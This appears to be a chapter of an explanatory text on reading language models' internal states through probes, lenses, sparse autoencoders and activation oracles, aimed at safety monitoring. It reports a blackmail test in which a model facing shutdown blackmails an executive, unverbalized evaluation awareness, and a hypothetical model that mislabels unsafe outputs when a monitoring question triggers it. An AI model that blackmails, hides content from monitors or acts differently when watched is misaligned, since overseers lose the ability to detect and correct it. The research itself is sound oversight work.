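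## How a probe can be aimed at specific content

An observer can ask a model about anything they can put into words. Switching from "Are you interested in this conversation?" to "Do you expect the user to reject your second suggestion?" only requires typing a different sentence. A passive probe for the second content needs its own labelled examples, and it works only if the model has already represented that content at the tokens the probe reads. Leaving the text unchanged therefore makes it harder to target specific content, as well as harder to know what a probe measures.

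### Labels for one concept at a time

For their interest probe, Martorell and Bianchi needed two opposite system prompts and about two dozen neutral questions. The second suggestion takes more work because the observer has to find or write conversations in which the model makes at least two suggestions, and then label each one by whether the model expected a rejection. Recording whether the user rejected the suggestion is easy, but it doesn't show what the model expected, because a model can fail to foresee a rejection.

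A system prompt could tell the model that the user will dislike its second suggestion. A probe trained on such examples might respond to any mention of dislike, or to an expected rejection of the first suggestion. To rule that out, the examples would have to include conversations in which the model expects the user to reject neither suggestion, only the first, only the second, or both, much as Devbunova crossed layout with purpose. The resulting probe would be specific to an expected rejection of the second suggestion, and the observer would need another probe for the third.

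Labels can be hard to get even for a concept that many groups study. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) wanted to test whether any readout can detect evaluation awareness that a model doesn't mention. Knowing which dataset a prompt comes from doesn't reveal whether the model recognised it as a test at the time, and neither does asking the model in a separate interaction. Asking the model and counting its spontaneous mentions can even show opposite trends. The paper cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations when asked afterwards and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, while the rate of spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

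So they made their own labels by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add a section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most of the talk about evaluation from the model's written reasoning but kept the sign in its answers. Nobody can check directly that the sign appears exactly when the model recognises a test. However, on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5.0% of answers, and in 94.3% when the system prompt also stated that the interaction was an evaluation.

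### Content that appears only on request

Even with perfect labels, a probe can't find content the model has never computed. For example, a model that suggests two restaurants may not work out how the user will react to the second one unless someone asks. A passive probe would then correctly find nothing.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, show how much a question can change what an observer finds in a model's activations. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same short passage after one of two questions, which asked for either the next word or its part of speech. They used a readout called the Jacobian lens to search the activations at the passage's tokens for the word "adjective".

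After the first question, the model correctly continued the passage with an adjective, "unacceptable", but the word "adjective" appeared nowhere in the readout. After the second question, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage. The passage was the same both times, so only the question can explain the difference.

The model chose a suitable word both times, so it must have had some information about the part of speech both times. The same thing happened with line lengths. When the model continued a text with regular line breaks, it broke its own lines at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When asked for the length of a line, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the readout at twenty positions in the prompt. If a readout finds nothing, the content may therefore be absent, or it may be present in a form that the readout misses. A probe trained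 on labelled line lengths might have found the length in both cases.

### Reading words out of an activation

The logit lens avoids labels by applying the model's own output matrix, $W_U$, to an earlier layer $\ell$, as if the later layers did not exist:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output matrix. The result is a probability for each token, so an observer can list the most likely tokens or look up a particular word. The method needs no examples or training.

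This method works only if the model already stores a concept along the direction the concept will have at the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) lists cases where this assumption does not hold: the readout is unreliable in early layers, favours some tokens regardless of the input, and fails entirely on some models, including the older open models BLOOM and OPT.

Gurnee and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens to correct for the change of direction between layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each coordinate of one vector changes when each coordinate of another changes slightly. They measure how a small change to the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final activations at that position and all later ones, and average over positions and over a thousand ordinary texts:

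$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t$$

The readout then replaces $h_\ell$ in the logit lens with $J_\ell h_\ell$. If $J_\ell$ leaves every vector unchanged, the two lenses are the same.

Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the output matrix scores the word "reject" by the second one. A middle layer stores the idea of rejection in the first coordinate, as $h = (3, 0)$, and later layers add the first coordinate to the second. Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens gives "reject" a score of 0. The Jacobian lens gives it a score of 3:

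$$J h = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction for one token, and the dot product of an activation with that row gives the same kind of score as a probe. To look for "bored", an observer can use the row for "bored" instead of collecting bored replies.

There is fairly good evidence that this readout works for content that fits into one word. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this type, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. They also compared lenses on six sets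 of prompts for which they knew the unspoken word in advance. The Jacobian lens recovered the word more reliably than the logit lens on every set, though by a modest margin on two of them. A third method, the tuned lens, did worst. It is trained to match the model's final output, so it tends to show the final answer early and skip the intermediate steps.

The lens picks up roughly what the model can say. In another experiment, the model thought of an item from a category and then named it. The researchers split their vector for each concept into a part built from a few lens directions, which carried only 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. When they swapped the small part for that of another item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The lens therefore gives a passive estimate of the answer the model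 would give if asked, which is one of the three senses of "internal state".

The lens can only show single tokens, which is a serious limitation. "Prompt injection", an attack hidden in text that a model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection" separately. The lens also doesn't show how words relate to each other. If "user", "reject" and "second" all score high, the model may be predicting that the user will reject its second suggestion, or it may be about to reject the user's second request. A high score for "bored" might come from a user's account of a dull job rather than from anything about the model. The readouts make little sense in roughly the first third of the layers, and sometimes in later ones.

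Two papers extend the method. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looks for named entities at the token where an agent's answer begins. It represents a longer name by the first token of each of its main words and counts the name as present if any of those tokens ranks in the top 100. It then subtracts the rate for a control name. *U-Space* (2026) uses a set of anchor words to aim the lens at uncertainty. Its lens depends only on the model, so the same lens works for every task. Researchers still have to choose the words, and a poor choice can miss content that is there.

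Anthropic's blackmail test is a favorable case for the lens. In it, Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The lens's readout included "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. But they had picked the words from readouts of the same six prompts, so the result doesn't show how well a fixed list would work on new prompts.

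Donnelly and colleagues tested that harder task with their section sign as the label. They tried ten linear probes, activation oracles, and 22 Jacobian lens readouts based on the probabilities of words about evaluation and deployment. No method reliably predicted which runs would contain the sign, even though the model relied on conspicuous cues such as exam-style questions. They built every readout on the original model and applied it to the fine-tuned one, and fine-tuning may have moved some of the relevant directions. Still, finding "fake" in one revealing transcript is much easier than classifying thousands of prompts one by one.

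### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder has no fixed vocabulary. It learns its own list of candidate features from a large collection of activations. One common version computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + c$$

and training adjusts the matrices and offsets so that $\hat{h}$ comes close to the original activation $h$. The vector $z$ has far more entries than $h$, but TopK keeps only the $k$ largest and sets the others to zero. Each entry that survives adds one direction to $\hat{h}$, so the autoencoder describes the activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one recognisable thing, such as insults or French.

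Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, trained a sparse autoencoder at OpenAI with about 512,000 features, of which 64 are active at a typical token. They trained it first on the activations of GPT-4o's base model over 136 billion tokens of text, then on those of the chat version over 7.7 billion tokens of conversation.

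None of this requires labels, but the features come without names, so a person or another model has to read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and describe what they have in common. An observer is also limited to the features on the list. If it has one for rejection but none for the expected rejection of a second suggestion, the observer has to use the more general feature. Keeping only 64 entries also discards information, as Tillman and Mossing point out.

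A few labelled examples can replace the search through descriptions. Tillman and Mossing averaged each feature separately over the positive and negative examples, kept the 1,000 features whose two averages differed most, and trained a logistic regression probe on those. With the largest training set, ten features were enough to get competitive results for harassment.

Before training the probe, the researchers took each feature's highest value over all tokens of the text, a step called max-pooling. If a feature for threats has the values 0, 0, 5 and 0 at four tokens, the pooled value is 5, whereas the average would be 1.25. So a threat in one sentence of a long conversation still counts fully. Max-pooling made probes on ordinary activations worse. A single coordinate of an ordinary activation usually mixes many features, so its highest value has no clear meaning.

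### Prompted probing

Prompted probing aims a probe at specific content by adding a question about that content to the text. Suppose we want to know whether the text "Bob punches Joe" contains violence. Tillman and Mossing put the text into a message that ends with the question "Does the passage contain violence?", followed by the marker that opens the model's turn. They record the activation at the last token, just before the answer would begin, and train a logistic regression probe on such activations. The probe doesn't use the "Yes" or "No" that the model would write.

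The experiment used two templates. The prefix-and-suffix version mentions violence both before and after the passage, and the prefix asks the model to evaluate whether the text that follows contains it. The suffix-only version starts with the passage and mentions violence only afterwards.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a prefix can change the activations at "punches" but a suffix can't. A prefix that mentions violence may lead the model to represent things in the passage that it otherwise wouldn't, as Sonnet 4.5 did when asked in advance about the part of speech. With a suffix, the model has to extract the answer from what it stored while reading the passage without a particular task.

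A suffix also requires less computation when there are several questions. For a conversation of 1,000 tokens and ten questions of 50 tokens each, the model can process the conversation once and each question once as a suffix, for a total of $1{,}000 + 10 \times 50 = 1{,}500$ tokens. With a different prefix for each question, it has to reprocess the whole conversation every time, which takes more than $10 \times 1{,}050 = 10{,}500$ tokens. Tillman and Mossing found that a suffix alone gave almost as much improvement as a prefix and suffix together, and they used it for their main results.

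The large shift that Martorell and Bianchi found after a question matters less here, because prompted probing uses activations from after the question for both training and testing. If the question added the same vector $d$ to every activation, the probe's score would be

$$w \cdot (h + d) + b = w \cdot h + (b + w \cdot d)$$

and training would simply choose a different offset. A real question also changes which conversations score high, as theirs did. That can help a classifier, if the question brings out the right differences, but it means that the new ranking isn't the ranking from before the question.

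The template changes the model's activations more than necessary, which is a problem for studying the model's own state. Tillman and Mossing converted each conversation to plain text, labeled "User:" and "Assistant:", and put it inside a single user message. The model then reads its earlier replies as part of a document to be judged, so even with a suffix, the activations at those replies differ from those during the original conversation. This hardly matters for detecting violence. To study the model's interest, an observer would do better to add the question to a copy of the real conversation and discard the copy afterward.

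### Four readouts with growing training data

Tillman and Mossing compared prompted probing with the alternatives on a snapshot of GPT-4o as used in ChatGPT. They set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing:

| Task | Source of the texts | Positive test cases | Negative test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Passages labelled by experts | 149 | 373 |
| Violence | The same passages | 222 | 300 |
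| Wrong factual answers | GPT-4o's answers to SimpleQA questions | 1,013 | 1,017 |
| Sentiment | Film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes | 871 | 835 |

SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions chosen because GPT-4o tends to get them wrong. The model answered each question five times, and another model graded the answers using an answer key.

They compared four readouts. The plain probe read the last token of the text with no question added. The prompted probe read the last token after the suffix question. The autoencoder probe used the max-pooled features, with no question. For the direct answer, they asked the model the question and subtracted its score for "No" from its score for "Yes", which needs no training examples. They plotted the AUROC of each probe against the number of positive examples used to train it.

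With few training examples, the prompted probe was generally the best of the three, and it led the plain probe by the most. The autoencoder probe caught up with it as the training set grew. The direct answer was a good baseline, but any of the three probes could beat it with enough examples. On wrong factual answers, all the probes did much better than the direct answer.

The autoencoder probe did poorly on sentiment when there were few examples, which Tillman and Mossing traced to pooling across tokens. The results improved when they read the autoencoder only at the last token. This suggests that the model had summarised the review's sentiment there and that the other tokens mostly added noise.

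They also trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages. Separately, they trained probes on conversations and tested them on isolated texts, and did the reverse. In four such comparisons, the prompted probe generalized at least as well as the plain probe. The autoencoder probe generalized worse than the plain probe in two of them.

**Combining readouts.** A prompted probe already requires the model to process the question, so reading the model's direct answer as well takes no extra computation. Tillman and Mossing trained a second classifier on the probe's score and the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". It did only about as well as the better of the two readouts, so the weaker one apparently added little information. Adding a question to the autoencoder probe didn't help much either.

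They also tested linear artificial tomography, a method from earlier work by Andy Zou and colleagues that uses a question but almost no labels. It takes the differences between pairs of activations after the question and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. Labels are needed only to decide which end of the direction is positive. The method sometimes did about as well as probes trained on few examples, but it never beat asking the model directly. This evidence favours asking directly when there are no labelled examples.

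The direct answer could probably have done better, because Tillman and Mossing put little effort into wording their questions and didn't let the model reason before answering. Adding up to 32 solved examples to the prompt didn't help, and on harassment and violence more examples tended to make the results worse. But the direct answer used the prefix-and-suffix template, while the probes in the main comparison used only the suffix, so the template doesn't explain why the probes did better.

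The result on factual answers has another possible explanation. Tillman and Mossing kept only questions that the model had answered correctly all five times or wrongly all five times, so every answer to a given question has the same label. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising questions on topics the model knows little about, without assessing the answer. Adding questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time would help to distinguish these explanations, because answers to the same question would then have different labels.

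They also didn't compare the probes with a model fine-tuned for each task, which is often the best choice when labels are plentiful. They mention that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a larger dataset, matched or slightly exceeded their best results on harassment and violence.

None of the four tasks tests whether a question can make a model work out something it otherwise wouldn't, such as the user's likely reaction to a second suggestion, or whether a probe can then read it. Prompted probing ought to help most in such cases. The tasks involve content such as violence or a reviewer's opinion, which a model probably represents while reading, whether or not anyone asks. Given enough data, the autoencoder probe, which can only gather what is already in the activations, did about as well as the prompted probe. Tillman and Mossing take this as a sign that the question added little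 to the activations.

### A question as a trigger

Adding a question also gives the model a chance to respond to being monitored. Tillman and Mossing worry about a future model that monitors its own outputs, or those of a copy, and has learned in training to label unsafe ones as safe. A monitoring question could trigger this behavior, and the model might then change both its answer and the activations that a prompted probe reads. A passive probe can't trigger it this way because it requires no additional forward pass.

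They see no sign of this problem yet, because prompted probes did well at detecting GPT-4o's own wrong answers. This is only limited reassurance because, as they acknowledge, nobody has tested the method on a model with a strong incentive to hide something from its monitor. A passive probe's advantage also doesn't extend to every kind of deception. A model could still learn to keep certain content out of its activations at all times, or recognise from the conversation that it is probably being observed.

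### Reading before and after the question

An observer who asks a question in a discarded branch can give one probe the activations from both before and after the question. *What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) does something similar with maths problems. A "student" model solves a problem step by step, and the experimenters interrupt it to have it write a question about one of its steps for a "teacher", usually the same model. They record the student's final-layer activation at the last token before the question and at the last token after it, join the two vectors end to end, and train a small neural network on them to predict how often the student will reach the correct answer. The probe predicts this before the teacher replies, so it can't use the teacher's help.

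A probe with both vectors can use the change between them. In the simplest, linear case its score is

$$s = w_1 \cdot h_{\text{before}} + w_2 \cdot h_{\text{after}}$$

and with $w_1 = -w_2$ this becomes $w_2 \cdot (h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}})$, which depends only on what the question changed. With $w_2 = 0$, it is an ordinary passive probe.

Luo and colleagues report that the two activations together predicted correctness better than either alone, which they interpret as evidence that the change itself is informative. The numbers they give are less clear. An appendix compares the combined probe with an older one that used only the activation before the question. For Qwen3-1.7B, the share of variance explained rose from 60% to 80%, but this was because correctness varied twice as much in the new data. The average squared error hardly moved, from 0.049 to 0.048. The older probe also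 predicted a second quantity, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of adding the second activation.

The predictions are useful but not strong. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25. The main text gives scores of 0.157 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.121 for Qwen3-14B, but a table in the appendix gives 0.197 and 0.195 for the same models. In that table, the correlation between the prediction and correctness ranges from 0.21 to 0.33 across the four models tested.

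Luo and colleagues also had the student write several different questions from the same point and scored each one. The final answers were least accurate where the scores differed most. An observer using discarded branches could likewise ask a question in several wordings and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning.

Predicting errors didn't make them easy to fix. In one version, the decision to interrupt the student and let it use the teacher's reply depended on both the probe and a separate model that grades reasoning steps. The student would have got 51.4% of the problems selected this way wrong. The interruptions fixed some of these errors but spoiled some correct solutions, and accuracy on the selected problems rose by only 0.22 percentage points.

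In this experiment, the student writes its own question, and the wording depends on what it is uncertain about. The activation after the question therefore reflects both the student's selection of the question and the question's effect on it. An observer's fixed question would not involve that selection, and the resulting change in activation might be less informative. Luo and colleagues also studied only maths, where answers are easy to check.

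### What the added question gives up

Prompted probing lets an observer use a prompt to direct the model to specific content, then train a probe on fewer examples than a plain probe would need. The observer still has to supply those examples, and for the second suggestion they are as hard to label as before.

Aiming a probe with a question means the observer can no longer claim that the score describes a state the model would have been in without the question. Adding the question as a suffix in a discarded branch leaves the conversation's own activations intact, but the prompted probe reads a token that exists only because of the question. The content it detects there may have been present before the question, or the question may have produced it.

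An observer can partly check whether the model already held the content before the question by training a plain probe on the earlier tokens, using the same labels. If this probe does as well as the prompted probe on new conversations, the content was probably already there, and the observer can drop the question. If it does much worse, the model may have worked the content out only when asked, or it may have held it earlier in a form or at a token that the plain probe missed.

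## Putting the question to a second model that reads the activations

An observer can put a question about specific content to a second language model, which leaves the observed model's text unchanged. The observer runs the observed model on the conversation, records its activations, and inserts them into the second model along with the question. Researchers call a second model trained for this an activation oracle.

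For the conversation about moving to a new city, the observer could record the activations at the third reply and ask the oracle whether the assistant is interested. The observer could then use the same recording to ask whether the assistant expects the user to reject its second suggestion. The observed model processes neither question, so a passive probe would read the same activations.

### Inserting activations into a prompt

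In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. Each oracle starts as a copy of the model whose activations it will read. For the three open models, training adjusts only a small set of weights added to the copy, called a LoRA adapter.

The oracle's prompt gives a layer number, then one placeholder token for each activation, then the question. For three activations from layer 18 of a model reading a film review, the prompt consists of "Layer 18:", three question marks as placeholders, and "Is this a positive sentiment?". The oracle processes this prompt in the usual way up to its second layer. There, software adds the recorded activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder, after rescaling it to the same length:

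$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Suppose the oracle's activation is (0, 3) and the recorded one is (30, 40), which has length 50 and direction (0.6, 0.8). The software multiplies that direction by 3, the length of the oracle's activation, and adds the resulting (1.8, 2.4) to the oracle's activation to get (1.8, 5.4). The later layers process this sum like the activation of any other token.

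A recorded activation of (3, 4) would give the same result, so the oracle receives the direction of an activation but not its length. A difference-of-means probe does use the length, since its score doubles when the activation doubles. But the rescaling lets the oracle accept vectors of very different sizes, including differences between two activations.

### Training on a million examples

The design builds on two earlier methods. *Patchscopes*, by Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), inserts activations into a model that has not been specially trained to read them. *LatentQA*, by Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt (2024), fine-tunes the reader on activations paired with written questions and answers. LatentQA overwrites the placeholder's activation instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried overwriting at the second layer, the norms of the activations arriving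 at the placeholders grew by a factor of about 100,000 during training, so they switched to adding.

They kept LatentQA's questions about system prompts and added two other tasks:

| Task | Training examples | What the oracle has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Which tokens came before or after the recorded ones |
| Classification, from seven datasets | 336,000 | Yes-or-no questions such as "Is this statement true?" |
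| System prompts | 64,000 | Questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" |

Context prediction needs no labels because the text supplies the answer. Training on it also helped the oracle answer other questions. An oracle trained on 400,000 examples, 60% of them context prediction, did better on most tests than one trained on the same number with none.

The training activations came from layers at 25%, 50% and 75% of the model's depth, and most tests used the middle one. Training took about 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B. After that, a new question requires no new examples.

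Every answer in this training set describes neighbouring words, a property of a passage, or an instruction in a system prompt. None comes from a record of how interested the observed model was or what it expected a user to do, so an oracle that answers a question about either is extrapolating from questions about text.

Other groups have since changed the design. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (2026), for example, pair a model that describes an activation in words with one that reconstructs the activation from the description. They can be trained without written answers, but they produce a description instead of answering a chosen question.

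### Tests in which the text lacks the answer

To show that an oracle can get more from activations than just the words of the conversation, researchers need cases in which those words don't contain the answer. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that another group had fine-tuned to play the game Taboo. Each version gives hints about one secret word but never writes it. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original Gemma.

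In the test, a user demanded the secret word and the model gave a harmless reply. The oracle was given the activations and the question "What is the secret word in this text?". It named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier activation-reading method, which was based on the logit lens. On a second task, Llama 3.3 70B followed a hidden instruction that it had learned to decode and keep secret. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier method. On a third task, a model had learned to assume that the user was a particular gender, and the oracle identified which gender about 97% of the time.

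Text-only methods remained competitive with the oracle. The best of them had the model continue a user message that began with words like "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three tasks and did worse on the third.

Asking the model directly worked far better than asking an oracle when the model had no reason to hide the answer. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 invented people, then recorded activations on a sentence that gave only a person's name, such as "My name is Maria Silva". When asked for a fact such as the person's favourite food, the oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained readers. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The fine-tuned open models themselves answered the same kind of question correctly over 80% of the time.

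The ranking changed on yes-or-no questions such as "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?" The fine-tuned models answered only about 55% of these correctly, and the Qwen and Llama oracles did better than the models they were reading. So an oracle can sometimes report information that the observed model fails to use in its own answer.

These experiments provide little evidence about how oracles compare with trained probes, because too few people had each attribute to train a probe on the biographies. Another group was able to train linear probes on a related dataset, and these reached 25%, but the difference in data makes that figure only a rough guide.

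The oracle can also read what fine-tuning has changed. Karvonen and colleagues gave a harmless request for a joke to a model and to a version of it fine-tuned on harmful advice. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and had the oracle describe the difference. An auditing agent then used the descriptions to guess what the fine-tuning had been about. Its guesses averaged 2 points out of 5, enough for naming the topic, such as finance, but not for noticing that the advice was harmful. An earlier method that needed tuning for each model scored about the same.

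In an informal test of error detection, Qwen3-8B wrote a description of the film *Her* with 14 details, three of them false. The oracle flagged three details as doubtful, two of which were false. Asking Qwen3-8B follow-up questions worked about as well. Karvonen and colleagues didn't pursue this use because they saw no clear advantage over simply asking, though one example can't settle which method is better.

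### Recovered text, outside knowledge and vague answers

Arya Jakkli, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tried the published Qwen3 oracles on safety tasks in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026). In a post about the same work, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, they report that the oracles gave some signal on tasks close to the training data but were of little practical use on the safety tasks.

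Many apparent successes could also be explained by text inversion, in which the oracle recovers words near an activation and paraphrases them. It can do this because most of its training consists of predicting such words. If the assistant wrote "What an exciting fresh start!", the oracle could recover the phrase and answer that the assistant is interested. Anyone with the transcript could give the same answer, so the activations would have added nothing.

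Karvonen and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. In two thirds of the classification examples, they gave the oracle only one activation, because it could solve many of the tasks by reconstructing the text from a long sequence.

The oracle is a capable language model, so it can also answer from what it learned in training. If asked which country the observed model places Canberra in, it could answer "Australia" without using the activations. An observer can check for this by repeating the question with no activations, or with activations from another conversation. If the answer stays the same, the activations probably had little effect on it.

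Other answers are too vague to check, such as "The assistant is considering how to respond", which would fit almost any conversation. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) reports that Jakkli and colleagues found this problem in about half of the free-text answers. When pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently made up details.

Better training data reduces these problems somewhat. Jan Bauer, Celeste De Schamphelaere and colleagues argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that LatentQA's questions encouraged vagueness, partly because they concern details of a user's prompt instead of the model's reasoning. They replaced these with questions about text the observed model had written, chosen so that the oracle could not answer them just by recovering nearby words. The oracle's score on their collection of tests,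 adjusted so that guessing gives 0, rose from 0.244 to 0.310. They call the gain in capability marginal in a post on the project, also titled *Building better activation oracles*, but found the new oracles considerably easier to use.

### A word the oracle learns not to report

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on an original model and then applied it to fine-tuned versions of that model. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the fine-tuned version it will read can make it much worse at finding what that version hides.

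They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Cooperative copies give hints about the word, while strict copies refuse to reveal anything. They then trained one oracle per copy on that copy's activations, using the same questions and answers each time, and tested every oracle on every copy. They recorded the activations in five situations, including when the copy was giving a hint and when it was answering an unrelated request. The table shows the results for cooperative copies fine-tuned only on the game.

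| Model that supplied the oracle's training activations | Exact word named | Word or close associate named |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| Copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

For strict copies, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

The blind spot is in the oracle, not in the model it reads. Bersia and Gaintseva showed this by having oracles read copies that hide both "leaf" and "moon". The oracle trained on the leaf copy gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on the moon copy did the reverse.

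The oracle's own activations still contained the hidden word. A linear probe on them at layer 33 identified the word far more often than the 20% expected from guessing. Removing the adapter's changes from layers 18 to 23 restored more of the word's probability than removing them from any other range. So the oracle's answer left out information that was decodable from its activations, just as any model's output can.

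A likely cause is that the hidden word leaves a trace in every training activation but no training answer depends on it, so the oracle learns to ignore it. Bersia and Gaintseva did not test this directly. If this explanation is right, the oracle is most likely to miss traits that a model has in every conversation, such as steady cheerfulness. Training the oracle on an earlier version of the model without the trait would avoid the problem, but such a version may not exist for traits that arise in the model's original training.

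The study covers five words in one small model. Bersia and Gaintseva also inserted activations at the oracle's layer 18, a much later layer than Karvonen and colleagues used. Nobody has tested whether the insertion point affects the size of the blind spot.

### How far to trust an answer

Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and the oracles often answer even when they have little evidence. Torrielli and colleagues tested five ways of assigning a confidence level to each answer. They used the secret-word game with 20 words and four oracles, for models of 8 to 27 billion parameters. For each word, they combined 100 prompts to the observed model with three wordings of the question to the oracle, for a total of 6,000 samples per oracle.

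The table gives the AUROC of five confidence measures for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Three of them let the oracle answer freely. One of these uses the probability of its answer. The other two ask the oracle how confident it is, and use either the number from 0 to 100 that it writes or the probability it gives to the label "very high". A fourth measure draws 20 answers at random and takes the share that agree with the most common one. The last, forced choice, calculates the probability of each of the 20 candidate words and picks the highest.

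| Confidence | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Probability of "very high" | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 answers | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Forced choice | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The confidence score an oracle writes down is useless as an estimate of its accuracy. The Gemma 2 oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6 oracle gave higher scores on average when it was wrong. Across the four oracles, the gap between written confidence and accuracy averaged 56 to 78 percentage points. The gap averaged 6 to 18 points when confidence was instead measured by agreement among 20 answers.

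The oracle was also right more often with forced choice, at 53% to 65% of the time compared with 22% to 43% for free answers. Almost all the wrong free answers named none of the 20 candidates. The oracle wrote "secret", "password" or nothing, and often repeated a word from the question. In those samples, forced choice found the secret word a third to a half of the time. The free answer therefore contains less information than the oracle has read from the activations, just as a sampled digit contained less information than the probabilities behind a model's rating.

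An observer who wants to know whether an assistant is interested can use forced choice and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". An auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal has no list of candidates, so they have to rely on free answers. Torrielli and colleagues recommend the agreement method for free answers.

The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of method. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle was right 41% of the time with activations from three quarters of the way through the model, but only 6% of the time with those from the middle. Torrielli and colleagues could pick the better layer because they knew the secret words, which an observer can't do for a state with no known answers.

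### Training the observed model to answer

Another approach is to train the observed model itself to answer questions about its behaviour accurately. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) does this with Qwen3.6-27B by adding a third role, the observer, to those of user and assistant. The observer's questions and answers branch off from the conversation and are then discarded, so they never enter the assistant's context. The observer can attend to the whole conversation at every layer, whereas the oracles of Karvonen and colleagues receive activations from only one layer at a time.

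Half of the roughly 45,000 main training examples ask what the assistant will do next, with answers taken from five sampled responses. The other half concern a response written under a system prompt that gives the assistant a trait, such as talking like a pirate. The observer sees the response without the system prompt and answers questions about it. Extra training steps keep the assistant's output close to the original.

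The tests include whether the assistant changed a moral judgment to please the user and whether it gave an answer it would otherwise reject. For the moral judgments, the researchers asked the same question 15 times without the user's opinion, so the correct label is based on how the model behaves in a comparable situation. The oracle in this comparison uses a newer method by Dami Choi and colleagues (2026), which inserts activations from every layer into the matching layer of the reader model. The figures are averages over five sets of tests.

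| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained observer role | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained on general honesty data | 0.864 |
| Different, more capable model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Same model reading the transcript as text | 0.793 |
| Follow-up question to the assistant | 0.776 |

The oracle did almost exactly as well as the same model reading the transcript. Access to activations therefore brought little or no advantage on average in these tests, which fits the concern about text inversion. The oracle was best at a different task, predicting features of a response before the assistant had written it. It was right 71% of the time, compared with 63% for the observer and 58% for the assistant. Its training suited it to this task, since a fifth of the examples asked for the content of upcoming responses.

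The oracle and the observer had different training data, but that doesn't seem to explain the observer's lead. An oracle trained on the observer's examples scored 0.817, below the 0.849 of the standard oracle on the same transcripts. (Both figures come from transcripts of the retrained assistant, so they are not comparable with the table.)

The researchers also trained two larger models the same way as the observer, but these models could read the conversations only as text. They scored 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that sharing weights with the assistant helps. But both did far worse than the untrained outside model in the table, so the training may instead have suited them badly.

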